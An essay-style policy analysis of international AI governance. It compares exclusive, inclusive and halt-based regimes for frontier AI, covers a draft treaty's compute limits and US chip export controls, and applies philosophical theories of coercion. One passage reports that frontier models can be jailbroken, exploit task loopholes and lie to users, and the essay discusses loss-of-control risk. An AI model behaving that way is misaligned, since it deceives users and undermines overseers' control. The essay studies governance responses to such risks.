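The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of two bodies the General Assembly created in 2025, has 40 experts from every region. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full assessment is due in 2027. The panel warned that by the time the evidence about advanced AI is clear, it may be too late for effective safeguards, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* reports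 that the panel also called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards. Its role is scientific, and it cannot regulate anyone.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs saw growing agreement that AI could help development and that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit from it. They also noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). In October the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair a second Dialogue,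 in New York in May 2027. The two ambassadors must also lead talks among governments on priorities for AI governance before a UN review in September 2027.

By December 2026, the UN had given almost every country a voice, but it had set no limits on frontier development and had no inspectors, so advocates of the inclusive baseline cannot cite the UN process as a working alternative. But the process was little more than a year old, so its lack of rules is weak evidence that it will never produce any. Chesterman gives a better reason for doubt, writing that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious when governments discussed global AI institutions at a UN summit in 2024.

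### What a wider membership gains and costs

Emery-Xu and colleagues think four kinds of regime might be able to govern military AI. The one they call NPT+ is closest to an exclusive AI regime. It combines non-proliferation with norms for how states that have the technology use it and some benefits for states that don't have it.

| Regime | Who holds the most advanced AI | Main attraction | Main weakness |
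|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | A club of leading states | Strong precedent and less intrusive monitoring | Members may keep racing one another |
| Verifiable Limits, including International Verification | States and companies, within common limits | Covers dangers that arise during development | Intrusive inspection, with no clear precedent among major powers |
| International Monopoly | One international body | Less racing, with less monitoring than Verifiable Limits | Somebody could capture the body |
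| Hegemony | One dominant state | Could arise without an agreement | Everyone depends on that state's restraint |

The choice between the first two depends largely on where the danger comes from. A club reduces the number of developers, but its members can still cut corners to get ahead of each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore think NPT+ is enough only if the temptation to take risks fades as the technology matures. That happened with nuclear weapons, because a country that could already retaliate gained little from one more warhead. If it does not happen with AI, the regime has to constrain the leading developers themselves. By the Oxford-hosted memo's figures, the United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity, so inspectors who could work in both countries would see most of what matters. An exclusive regime could also inspect its own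 members, as Belfield's agency would, but a regime without China could not inspect what happens there.

Inclusion may also make states more willing to comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect excluded states to resist if they suffer large economic losses without adequate compensation, and they expect companies inside the club to press for permission to sell to them. Partly effective exclusion can be worse than none, because a state with few chips and serious enemies is more likely to skimp on safety. A state with a say in the rules has less reason to evade them, but it may still refuse to join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that it may be hard to get states to adopt a global body's standards while they disagree about the risks. Governments could add pressure by making those standards a condition of access to their markets, as they do in civil aviation and shipping.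 Emery-Xu and colleagues think this could work for civilian AI but would not stop a military race.

Wider benefits are the most obvious attraction of an inclusive regime, but inclusion does not guarantee them. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's plans for spreading AI rely on private investment and could leave poorer countries more dependent on the same few companies. A country could therefore be represented at the UN and still rent all its AI from those companies.

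However, a larger membership usually means more governments that can block or delay an agreement. The Conference on Disarmament, where states negotiate by consensus, has produced no major agreement for more than a quarter of a century, although it and its predecessors produced one every few years for decades before that. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no arms control treaty since 1868 in which the major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention comes close, but the nuclear powers already had a better weapon, the treaty has no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union violated it.

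Inclusion can also spread dangerous knowledge. Researchers at a small drug company used AI to find 40,000 candidate toxic molecules within hours, including the nerve agent VX and many that they predicted would be far more toxic. Such work doesn't require a superpower's resources, and algorithms are easy to copy or steal. A regime that helped more countries build capable systems would therefore have to guard against misuse in more places.

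Common limits might even make a race worse. Without them, one developer might get so far ahead that the others gave up, leaving nobody with much reason to cut corners. Limits that hold the leaders back could keep many competitors close together and near a breakthrough. This fits the earlier finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader who knows a rival is close behind becomes careless.

Emery-Xu and colleagues judge NPT+ the most feasible of the multilateral regimes, but say it is too early to know which would work best. Their ranking supports the exclusive regime on feasibility, but does not show that it would leave the world safer than an inclusive regime would if states managed to build one.

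### How much extra risk inclusion can afford

The invented numbers from the first section show how much turns on safety. If no catastrophe occurs, the inclusive regime brings total benefits of 95 + 75 + 55 = 225, against 200 for the exclusive regime. The exclusive regime has a 5% risk of catastrophe, so its expected total is 0.95 × 200 = 190. If *p* is the risk under inclusion, the two totals are equal when

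(1 − p) × 225 = 190, so p = 1 − 190/225 ≈ 15.6%.

The inclusive regime does worse in total than the exclusive regime only if its risk is above about 15.6%, three times the exclusive regime's. The example assumed 8%, which leaves a wide margin, but that margin shrinks quickly under other assumptions.

*Break-even risk for inclusion (invented numbers)*

| Assumption | Inclusion has the higher total if its risk is below |
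|---|---|
| Original example | 15.6% |
| Poorer states benefit no more than under the exclusive regime (40 instead of 55) | 9.5% |
| A catastrophe also destroys 500 units of existing value | 8.3% |
| A catastrophe also destroys 1,000 units of existing value | 6.9% |

The second row shows the result if McNeil's objection were entirely right. The last two rows correct the example's generous assumption that a catastrophe would destroy only AI's benefits. If a catastrophe would also destroy much of what people already have, a small increase in risk can outweigh a large gain in benefits. With a loss of 1,000, inclusion at 8% risk does worse than exclusion.

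An inclusive regime may also take longer to negotiate, which would prolong uncoordinated competition and its risks. In the original example, the inclusive regime is still better as long as the extra wait adds less than about an 8.2% chance of catastrophe, because 207 × (1 − 0.082) ≈ 190. If each year of waiting carried a 2% risk, the inclusive regime could arrive four years later than the exclusive one and still be better, but not five.

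The groups also differ widely in how much risk they would accept for inclusion. The capable excluded states would prefer inclusion to exclusion up to a risk of about 37%, and the poorer states up to about 31%. The members would prefer exclusion even if inclusion carried no risk, because exclusion gives them 104.5 and inclusion gives them at most 95. Better evidence about safety could therefore settle which regime has the higher total without changing which one the members prefer.

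That argument is still largely about how much risk inclusion adds, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give reasons on both sides but no figure. The race model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a rough idea of the effect of one more developer. With µ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, a third team raises the probability of disaster from 0% to 33%. With an enmity of 1, it rises from 50% to 67%. Both increases exceed the 10.6-percentage-point gap between the exclusive regime's risk and the break-even point in the original example, but lower enmity could offset the effect of the extra team.

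The model also leaves out inspectors, so it describes the bridge powers' project, a third frontier developer with no outside verifier, better than it describes a regime with common rules. Abecassis and colleagues hope the project would instead push rivals towards safer practices, because responsible developers would attract scarce researchers. This is possible, but they have not tested it.

Equal rights, by contrast, would add few developers at first, because most countries do not have the chips to use them. The risk they add also depends on how well an exclusive regime would have contained its technology. Abecassis and colleagues report that openly released models generally trail the best closed ones by more than six months, but by only about three months on some capabilities. If the exclusive regime allowed such releases to continue, excluded countries would soon have similar systems anyway,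 so inclusion would add little danger from misuse. Inclusion would add more danger if the regime stopped the releases, which Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to demand once the models become dangerous enough.

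## The case for comparing with a global halt

An exclusive AI regime could remove its inequality by widening its membership or by having its members stop building frontier AI too. If frontier AI is so dangerous that most states must go without it, the members have to explain why they should keep building it. Under a global halt nobody builds it, so no state has a right to develop it that another lacks, and most of the danger used to justify the exclusion is gone too. People who make this argument think that, to be legitimate, the regime has to do better than a halt.

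### The members' reasons for an exemption

A member state might reply that it is more careful than the states it excludes. That is a reasonable answer for misuse, since the danger of an AI-designed pathogen depends on who has the system and how well they guard it. It is a weaker answer for loss of control, where the harm comes from the system itself, whatever its owner intended. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They note that companies have not solved easier problems, since users can still trick frontier models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. If they are right, the members have no special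 competence to justify an exemption.

Barnett and Scher's risk ratings follow the same division. Their scenario closest to an exclusive regime is a US national project to control AI development worldwide. They rate its risk of misuse as low, but its risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. For a halt, they rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium and the other three as low. The ratings are weak evidence, since their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favours a halt. But they help show where the disagreement lies, because keeping a technology from others can prevent misuse without making it controllable.

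The members could also argue that fewer developers means less danger, as *Racing to the Precipice* found in most cases. Cutting the number of developers from five to two may make the world safer even if the remaining two are no wiser than the others. But the same reasoning supports going from two to none, unless what the last two produce is worth the risk they impose on everyone.

A third reply is that somebody else would build it anyway. This is a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't count against an agreement under which everyone stops. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed, according to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Whether governments could reach such an agreement is a separate question, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the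 United States nor China was worried enough to try.

### A pause, a ban or a ceiling

Proposals to stop AI development differ in what they forbid and for how long. The best-known is a conditional pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Its more than 71,000 signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand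 for adequate safety measures.

A permanent ban would have no such conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a US bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A capability ceiling, by contrast, allows development up to a certain level. Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress, wants to prohibit superintelligence while other AI work for defence and economic competition continues. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* sets out this plan and describes a British bill that would ban superintelligence at home and commit the government to seeking an international ban.

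A permanent ban, a pause and a ceiling each give a different baseline. A permanent ban gives up the benefits of the forbidden systems for good, so it is the easiest of the three for an exclusive regime to improve on in terms of benefits. A pause only delays those benefits, but how it compares depends on what happens after it ends. A ceiling leaves much of the original problem in place, since states could still race or exclude one another below it. An exclusive regime could also adopt the ceiling for its own members, which would give it the ceiling's main safety benefit. It would then need another justification for excluding other states from the work that remained legal.

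A ceiling is also hard to define. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting the computing used in training, and accept that this is only a proxy.

### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have written a full draft treaty for a conditional pause. It aims to prevent superintelligence, but it would stop progress well before that point, ahead of any system that could take over AI research. It sets three limits on training, measured in computing operations:

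| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval, monitoring and techniques from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban applies from a low level of training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Stauffacher's binding core, described in the previous section, would apply only from a hundred to a thousand times this limit, and would regulate such systems without banning them.

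To enforce the limits, governments would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could complete a run of 10²² operations in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴, so smaller clusters could stay unmonitored.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make a fixed limit on computing ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 81 times as much computing today. The restrictions would cover research on better ways of training general-purpose models and on better AI chips, but not research on specific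 applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

The draft sets no fixed end date for the halt. Possible conditions for lifting it include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and think the halt might last for decades.

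### Equal prohibitions, unequal authority

Every party would face the same training limits, but some would have more power than others over how the agreement is run. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as the first members, and the two could admit others. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that manages the limits.

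A laboratory in Brazil that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. The body could approve exceptions to the training ban, such as for self-driving cars or medical technology, unless a Council member vetoed them. Amendments would take effect when the Council agreed. Other parties could recommend changes, but the Council could ignore them.

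The short-notice inspections of suspected sites also need the Council's consensus. Under the draft's wording, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, an option Brazil would not have. The two powers can use their intelligence agencies to watch each other, but a smaller state that suspected either of them would have to rely on the other to object.

Scher and colleagues defend this structure as a reflection of where power lies. No agreement could work without the two countries that lead in AI, neither would trust an inspection it did not control, and a small council can respond quickly. These are good reasons to give the two powers a large role, but they don't justify denying other states a vote. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the plan from If Anyone Builds It, has the same training limits, so its halt would be just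 as strict on paper, but its governing structure is very different. Every party has one vote in a conference that sets overall policy. A council of 15 runs the agreement, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and a simple majority can order an inspection.

The agreement would also constrain states that refuse to join. They could not normally buy AI chips from the parties, and any state that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Such a halt removes the unequal right to develop frontier AI, but it is still an institution that rules states without their consent. Its legitimacy therefore needs defending, as the exclusive regime's does.

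### Who pays for the delay

The most obvious objection to a halt is that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would forgo useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They reply that people could keep using existing AI systems and continue research on narrow applications. This reduces the loss, but the world would still go without discoveries that need a more capable general system.

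The losses from a halt would also be uneven. People who are old or seriously ill now would lose the most from a long delay, because a cure that arrives in thirty years will come too late for most of them. Their grandchildren would lose much less and would gain most of the added safety. A country's loss would depend on the benefits it would otherwise have received. A country with few doctors might gain more from a capable medical AI than a rich country would, but only if it had access. In the invented table from the first section, the regime's members give up 50 of their 110 units of benefit if they move from the exclusive regime to a halt and no catastrophe occurs. The poorer states give up only 2 of their 40, because the regime was giving them little beyond what a halt would. If the members shared the benefits generously, the poorer states would lose more from a halt.

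### Secret projects

Another objection is that somebody would cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Research is harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

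Scher lists 28 measures that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside AI companies, software that checks code for banned research, and sting operations. Some of these are not ready to use, but researchers would still need more computing to test their ideas at scale, which would make them easier to catch, and most people obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right, the remaining work would continue in secret, and its results would make each illegal training run cheaper.

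An exclusive regime also has to look for secret projects, so the objection counts against a halt only where the halt makes the problem worse. The halt does so in one way. If everyone else has stopped, a cheat could gain a lead that nobody is in a position to match, whereas the members of an exclusive regime would still be working at the frontier. Scher and colleagues recognise this, and expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves. But a halt is easier to police in another way. All frontier training would be illegal, so inspectors at a member's data centre would not have to distinguish safe training from unsafe. They would mainly have to check that the chips were running old models instead of training new ones, and slow connections between chips can make large-scale training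 impractical.

States outside the agreement are a related problem, since the least careful countries would carry on while the most careful slowed down. Scher's group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, answers that these states would struggle to get chips, and that the chips they had would wear out or become obsolete. The team also proposes incentives to join, such as access to supervised computing clusters and technical help for lower-income countries. This answer depends on China joining the halt, because otherwise the coalition would have less control over the chip supply, and China would still be racing with a large stock of chips.

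### The lead that a halt preserves

A halt on new training would leave existing models and chips with their owners. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running them, but a country without such a model could not legally train one while the halt lasted. Any transfer of chip-making equipment would need the Council's approval, so a newcomer would also struggle to build a chip industry. The United States would therefore keep most of its large lead in computing capacity.

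Openly released models would reduce the inequality, since anyone could go on using them. But owners or governments can refuse access to the best closed models. The US government has already used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A halt could therefore leave other countries dependent on American permission to use the most capable AI, with no right to develop a replacement.

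The holders could give up more. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for limits below the current maximum, but their draft would not require anyone to retire a model. They considered shutting down chip production or destroying existing chips, which would lengthen the time a cheat needed to build superintelligence, but rejected this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. The nuclear powers at least promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards disarmament, while the draft contains no such promise about existing models. It would apply equal rules to further training but leave the inequality in what states already hold.

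Existing models matter for a second reason. On the assumption that models from August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence, the draft lets people run them. In his 2026 paper, Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If so, governments would have to monitor what people use the models for as well as how people train them. Scher and colleagues warned that this would be more intrusive, and gave it as a reason to halt early.

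### How risky the exclusive regime would have to be

In the invented table, the halt has a total value of 151.5, against 190 for the exclusive regime. The regime's total benefit is 200 if no catastrophe occurs. If *p* is its risk of catastrophe, the two are equal when

(1 − p) × 200 = 151.5, so p ≈ 24%.

The halt therefore has the higher total only if the exclusive regime's risk is above about 24%, nearly five times the 5% in the example. The members would prefer a halt only if the risk were above 46%, and the poorer states only if it were above about 6%. The capable excluded states would prefer a halt even if the regime were perfectly safe, because they get 54.5 from the halt and at most 50 from the regime.

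Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. If that were the regime's risk, it would still beat the halt, with a total of 180. But that total still leaves out any loss beyond AI's benefits. Extinction would also destroy the lives of people now living and prevent those of everyone who would have come after them. If *L* is the value of all this, and the halt's own risk stays at 1%, the totals are equal when

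200(1 − p) − pL = 151.5 − 0.01L, so p = (48.5 + 0.01L)/(200 + L).

*Break-even risk for the halt (invented numbers)*

| Further value that a catastrophe would destroy (L) | Halt has the higher total if the exclusive regime's risk is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 500 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |

With a loss of 1,000, the halt already does slightly better than the exclusive regime at its original risk of 5%. As future generations get more weight, the break-even point approaches 1%, the risk of the halt itself, and in the limit only the difference in safety matters.

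But a fair calculation also has to count the benefits of AI that future generations would miss under a permanent ban. Suppose there are ten generations, each with the same benefits at stake, and ignore *L* for simplicity. Every generation loses the same amount under a permanent ban, so both sides of the first equation grow tenfold and the break-even risk stays at 24%. A pause that deprives only the first generation of its benefits has a value of 0.99 × (153 + 9 × 200) ≈ 1,933, compared with (1 − p) × 2,000 for the exclusive regime, so the break-even risk is about 3.3%.

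That figure depends on the 1% covering the whole future, including the time after development resumes. If the risk over that period were 5%, the break-even point would rise to about 7%. The argument from future generations is therefore much stronger for a pause than for a permanent ban, provided that researchers use the time to make AI safer. If they learned little, the world would face much the same danger when the pause ended, and the delay would have harmed today's patients.

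## The case for comparing with what excluded states are entitled to

Using a race, an inclusive regime or a halt as the baseline means asking how well states would do in another world, but not whether that world would treat them fairly. Suppose that without an exclusive AI regime the leading powers would hoard advanced chips, and a mid-sized country would get almost none. Against that baseline, a regime that sells the country a few chips makes it better off. But if the hoarding would have wronged the country, the regime's members can't justify what they do by pointing to something worse that they would otherwise have done.

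Advocates for excluded states can therefore argue that what would otherwise have happened is the wrong baseline if it would itself have been unjust. They instead compare what a state gets with what it has a right to, which is called an entitlement (or moralized) baseline. A non-moralized baseline describes what happened before, or what would otherwise have happened, without reference to rights.

Buchanan and Keohane accept part of this view. In their test, a rival institution counts against an existing one only if the rival is minimally morally acceptable. Advocates of the entitlement baseline add that being better than an unacceptable alternative should not count in a regime's favour either.

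### Threats and offers

Much of the theory comes from philosophical work on coercion, which Robert Nozick shaped with a 1969 essay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick thought one party coerces another when it credibly says it will attach a bad consequence to some action, and the other refrains partly to avoid that consequence. Most later writers agree that threats, but not offers, can coerce people.

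Threats and offers can sound identical. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. One can tell them apart by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. Someone who refuses the robber gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home, so the robber has made a threat. Someone who turns down a holiday package is no worse off than normal, because people don't normally get free holidays, so the salesman has made an offer.

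Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events. "Expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires, and he invented a case in which the two differ. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says one day that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer when compared with what usually happens, because a slave who refuses is no worse off than on any other day. But it is a threat when compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat him at all. *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener's entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls these the statistical and moral baselines.

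The slave case is a strong argument for the entitlement baseline. If the baseline is only what people expect to happen, a long record of abuse helps the abuser, because people come to expect the abuse and any relief from it looks generous. Likewise, if chip controls had lasted for twenty years, any easing of them would look generous.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. This gives the right answer for the slave, but in a dispute between states it would let the excluded state choose the baseline. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case. The Stanford entry points out that, on this view, a power company would be making a coercive threat if it threatened to cut off customers who don't pay, because they would prefer free electricity.

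Harry Frankfurt suggested comparing the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout on his theory, calls this the subtraction baseline. When a merchant raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they were last week. But without him they would have had nothing to buy, so he has made a worse offer, not a threat. This baseline also gives the right answer for the slave, since without the owner there would be no beatings. It can therefore identify some wrongs without a premise about rights.

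It has more trouble with a failure to help. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout from the same course, discusses a passer-by who will rescue a drowning stranger only for $10,000. Without the passer-by the stranger would drown, so the proposal is an offer. But if the passer-by has a duty to help, he is threatening to withhold something he owes. Frankfurt deals with such cases by treating the refusal of a benefit as a threat if the recipient can't readily get it elsewhere, would suffer seriously without it, and has to pay an unfair price. The last condition reintroduces a moral judgement.

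The drowning case comes from Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard work on coercion. He described three tests for setting a baseline: what would predictably happen, what morality requires, and how the recipient experiences the proposal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought that different purposes call for different baselines, but that deciding whether coercion is wrongful requires a moral one. For him, a threat is coercive only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. He also recognised exploitative offers, which leave people better off than they are but worse off than they should be.

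### Does the global order harm the poor?

The philosophers Thomas Pogge and Mathias Risse disagreed about baselines on a larger scale. Pogge holds that rich countries harm the global poor by imposing unjust international rules on them, and so owe them more than charity. Risse (2005), in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, replied that the global order does not harm the poor and can plausibly be credited with considerable improvements in human well-being.

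Risse considered three baselines:

- **Historical:** how people lived in earlier centuries.
- **Counterfactual:** how they would be living if Europeans had never conquered other continents.
- **State of nature:** how they would be living without states, in the condition that John Locke imagined.

He thought that only the historical comparison makes sense, because nobody can know the facts that the other two require. By that comparison, the last few centuries have brought enormous progress.

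Pogge, in *Baselines for Determining Harm*, welcomed Risse's scepticism about the other two baselines. If nobody can know how the poor would have fared without conquest or without states, then the rich can't defend their position by claiming the poor would have been just as badly off. He also rejected the historical baseline. In *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005), he wrote that people now living in rich countries are responsible only for the recent design of the global order, so the effects of the state system before about 1980 have little relevance. He compares the present rules with a just design, which would not foreseeably leave people in avoidable severe poverty.

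Pogge also uses a minimal moral baseline, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* traces to Locke. Under this baseline, a system of property is unacceptable if it leaves some people destitute by shutting them out of the world's natural resources without compensation, since nobody would rationally agree to it.

Much the same dispute arises over AI. A defender of an exclusive regime could say, like Risse, that poor countries will have far better AI under the regime than they had in 2020. A critic could answer, like Pogge, that the members are responsible for the rules they write now and should compare those rules with fair ones. The historical comparison is also weak because AI would probably have improved since 2020 under almost any rules.

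Pogge's standard protects people from severe deprivation, however, so it would help a poor excluded state much more than a rich one. One could also object that it relabels a failure to help as a harm. That objection has some force when a rich country merely declines to build data centres in a poor one, but less when a regime forbids the poor country to build something for itself.

### American chip controls

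These baselines can be applied to US export controls on advanced chips. The Commerce Department has restricted sales to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it added a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost no advanced chips. Most countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, fell in between. A country in this middle tier could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips over about two years, not counting sales to specially approved companies. It could double that allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington.

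Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It complained that the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The older controls on China remained. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change did not cover Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

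US controls also cover some chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Under pressure from Washington, the Netherlands has restricted exports of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Three ways to deny chips

These policies mix several acts that the baselines treat differently. A state can decline to sell its own chips or stop third countries from selling theirs, and a regime can offer chips to states that renounce frontier development. The first two are refusals, which can cause a loss but are not threats or offers until a government attaches a condition, such as "no chips unless you accept inspections". The proposal is then a threat if going without the chips would be a loss, and an offer otherwise.

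| Act | Baseline: what happened before, or what people expected | Baseline: what would happen without the intervention | Baseline: what the state is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to sell one's own chips | Loss if the state used to buy them | No loss if the government owns the chips; loss if it stops a willing company | Loss only if somebody owed the state a sale |
| Stopping third countries from selling | Loss if such sales were likely | Loss if the sellers were willing | Loss if states have a right to trade without interference and the sale would not wrongly endanger others |
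| Offering chips for renouncing frontier development | Threat if chips used to be freely on sale; offer if controls were already normal | Threat if the regime is what blocks the sales; offer if nobody would have sold anyway | Threat if the state has a right to the chips without this condition; otherwise an offer |

Declining to sell looks the most innocent, because nobody normally has a right to another person's goods. But the US government does not own Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would sell more of them to China without the government's order. Defenders of the controls tend to see the United States as a seller choosing its customers, while critics see a government blocking someone else's sale. On the subtraction baseline, the verdict depends on whether one removes only the government's order or the whole country, including Nvidia.

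Stopping third countries from selling is harder to defend. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a job at a bare living wage. The job is better than destitution. But if the employer also prevents anyone from building a boat to leave, Zimmerman regards the offer as coercive, because it should be compared with the position the islander would be in without that interference. A government that blocks other sellers and then offers its own chips on strict terms resembles that employer.

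Washington's best answer is that many foreign chips depend on American technology, and a country may withhold its own technology. This makes some apparent interference a refusal to supply, but it would not justify blocking a chip made without American input.

An agreement among chip producers can also turn separate refusals into interference. In Belfield's plan, all the main producers refuse to supply a state that does not comply with the safeguards. If South Korea would have sold to that state without the agreement, the agreement has stopped a willing seller, even though each producer appears only to be declining to sell its own goods.

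The middle tier of the 2025 rule shows how the baseline affects the third act. The rule offered a larger allowance in return for a security agreement, a milder condition than renouncing frontier AI. Compared with the open market that a country like Poland had before, this was a threat, because a country that refused would be left with a cap. If the cap had already been in place for ten years, the same proposal would have looked like a generous offer. On the entitlement baseline, it doesn't matter how long the cap has been in place.

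What a state must give up in return also matters. Frankfurt's theory covers a judge who tells a convicted thief to pay a $50 fine or go to prison for ten years. The judge threatens prison, but he also offers a bargain, since he could fairly have demanded much more than $50. Asking a state to give up frontier development may be fair if nobody should be doing it, but it is harder to call fair when those asking continue the same work themselves.

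None of this shows that a state facing such a threat has been coerced. China has a chip industry and strong AI models, so it may have a reasonable alternative to giving in. A country with neither is in a weaker position. On Nozick's account, a threat also has to succeed to count as coercion. If China kept building frontier AI after a regime demanded that it stop, it might lose a great deal without having been coerced.

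### Does the entitlement baseline assume its own conclusion?

Critics call moralized baselines circular. An excluded state says that the regime wrongs it by taking away something it had a right to. But the two sides disagree about whether it had a right to develop frontier AI in the first place. Kiener reports two related complaints, that moralized accounts make the concept of coercion redundant and that they explain things in the wrong order. If we must know that an act is wrong before we can call it coercive, then calling it coercive can't help to show that it is wrong.

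Scott Anderson makes the point about order with a robber and a policeman in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. The robber threatens to shoot a victim, and the policeman threatens to shoot the robber unless he stops. If only wrongful threats coerce, the policeman is not coercing anyone, which conflicts with the usual view that states rule partly by coercion. That definition would also make it hard to explain why a state may stop a private group from using force to make people follow good rules. The group's aims may be as good as the state's, and the objection is to its use of coercion.

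Both sides can use Anderson's argument. A defender of an exclusive AI regime can admit that the regime coerces excluded states and argue that the coercion is justified, as the policeman's is. But a few states that enforce safety on everyone else may be more like the private group. A good purpose does not give them the policeman's authority, so the defender still has to show that the regime has the right to rule.

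Supporters of the entitlement baseline reply that the other baselines are not neutral either. Each treats a particular arrangement as normal, whether that is the open chip market of early 2022 or the export controls. The American legal scholar Robert Hale made a broader version of this argument in 1923. He observed that property is a power to exclude other people that the state backs with force. A factory owner who sets conditions for using the factory exercises coercive power, and so does a worker who withholds labour. Changing the law redistributes this power without reducing the total. On this view, a free market in chips is also a legal arrangement, and lifting a control does not restore a natural condition free of coercion.

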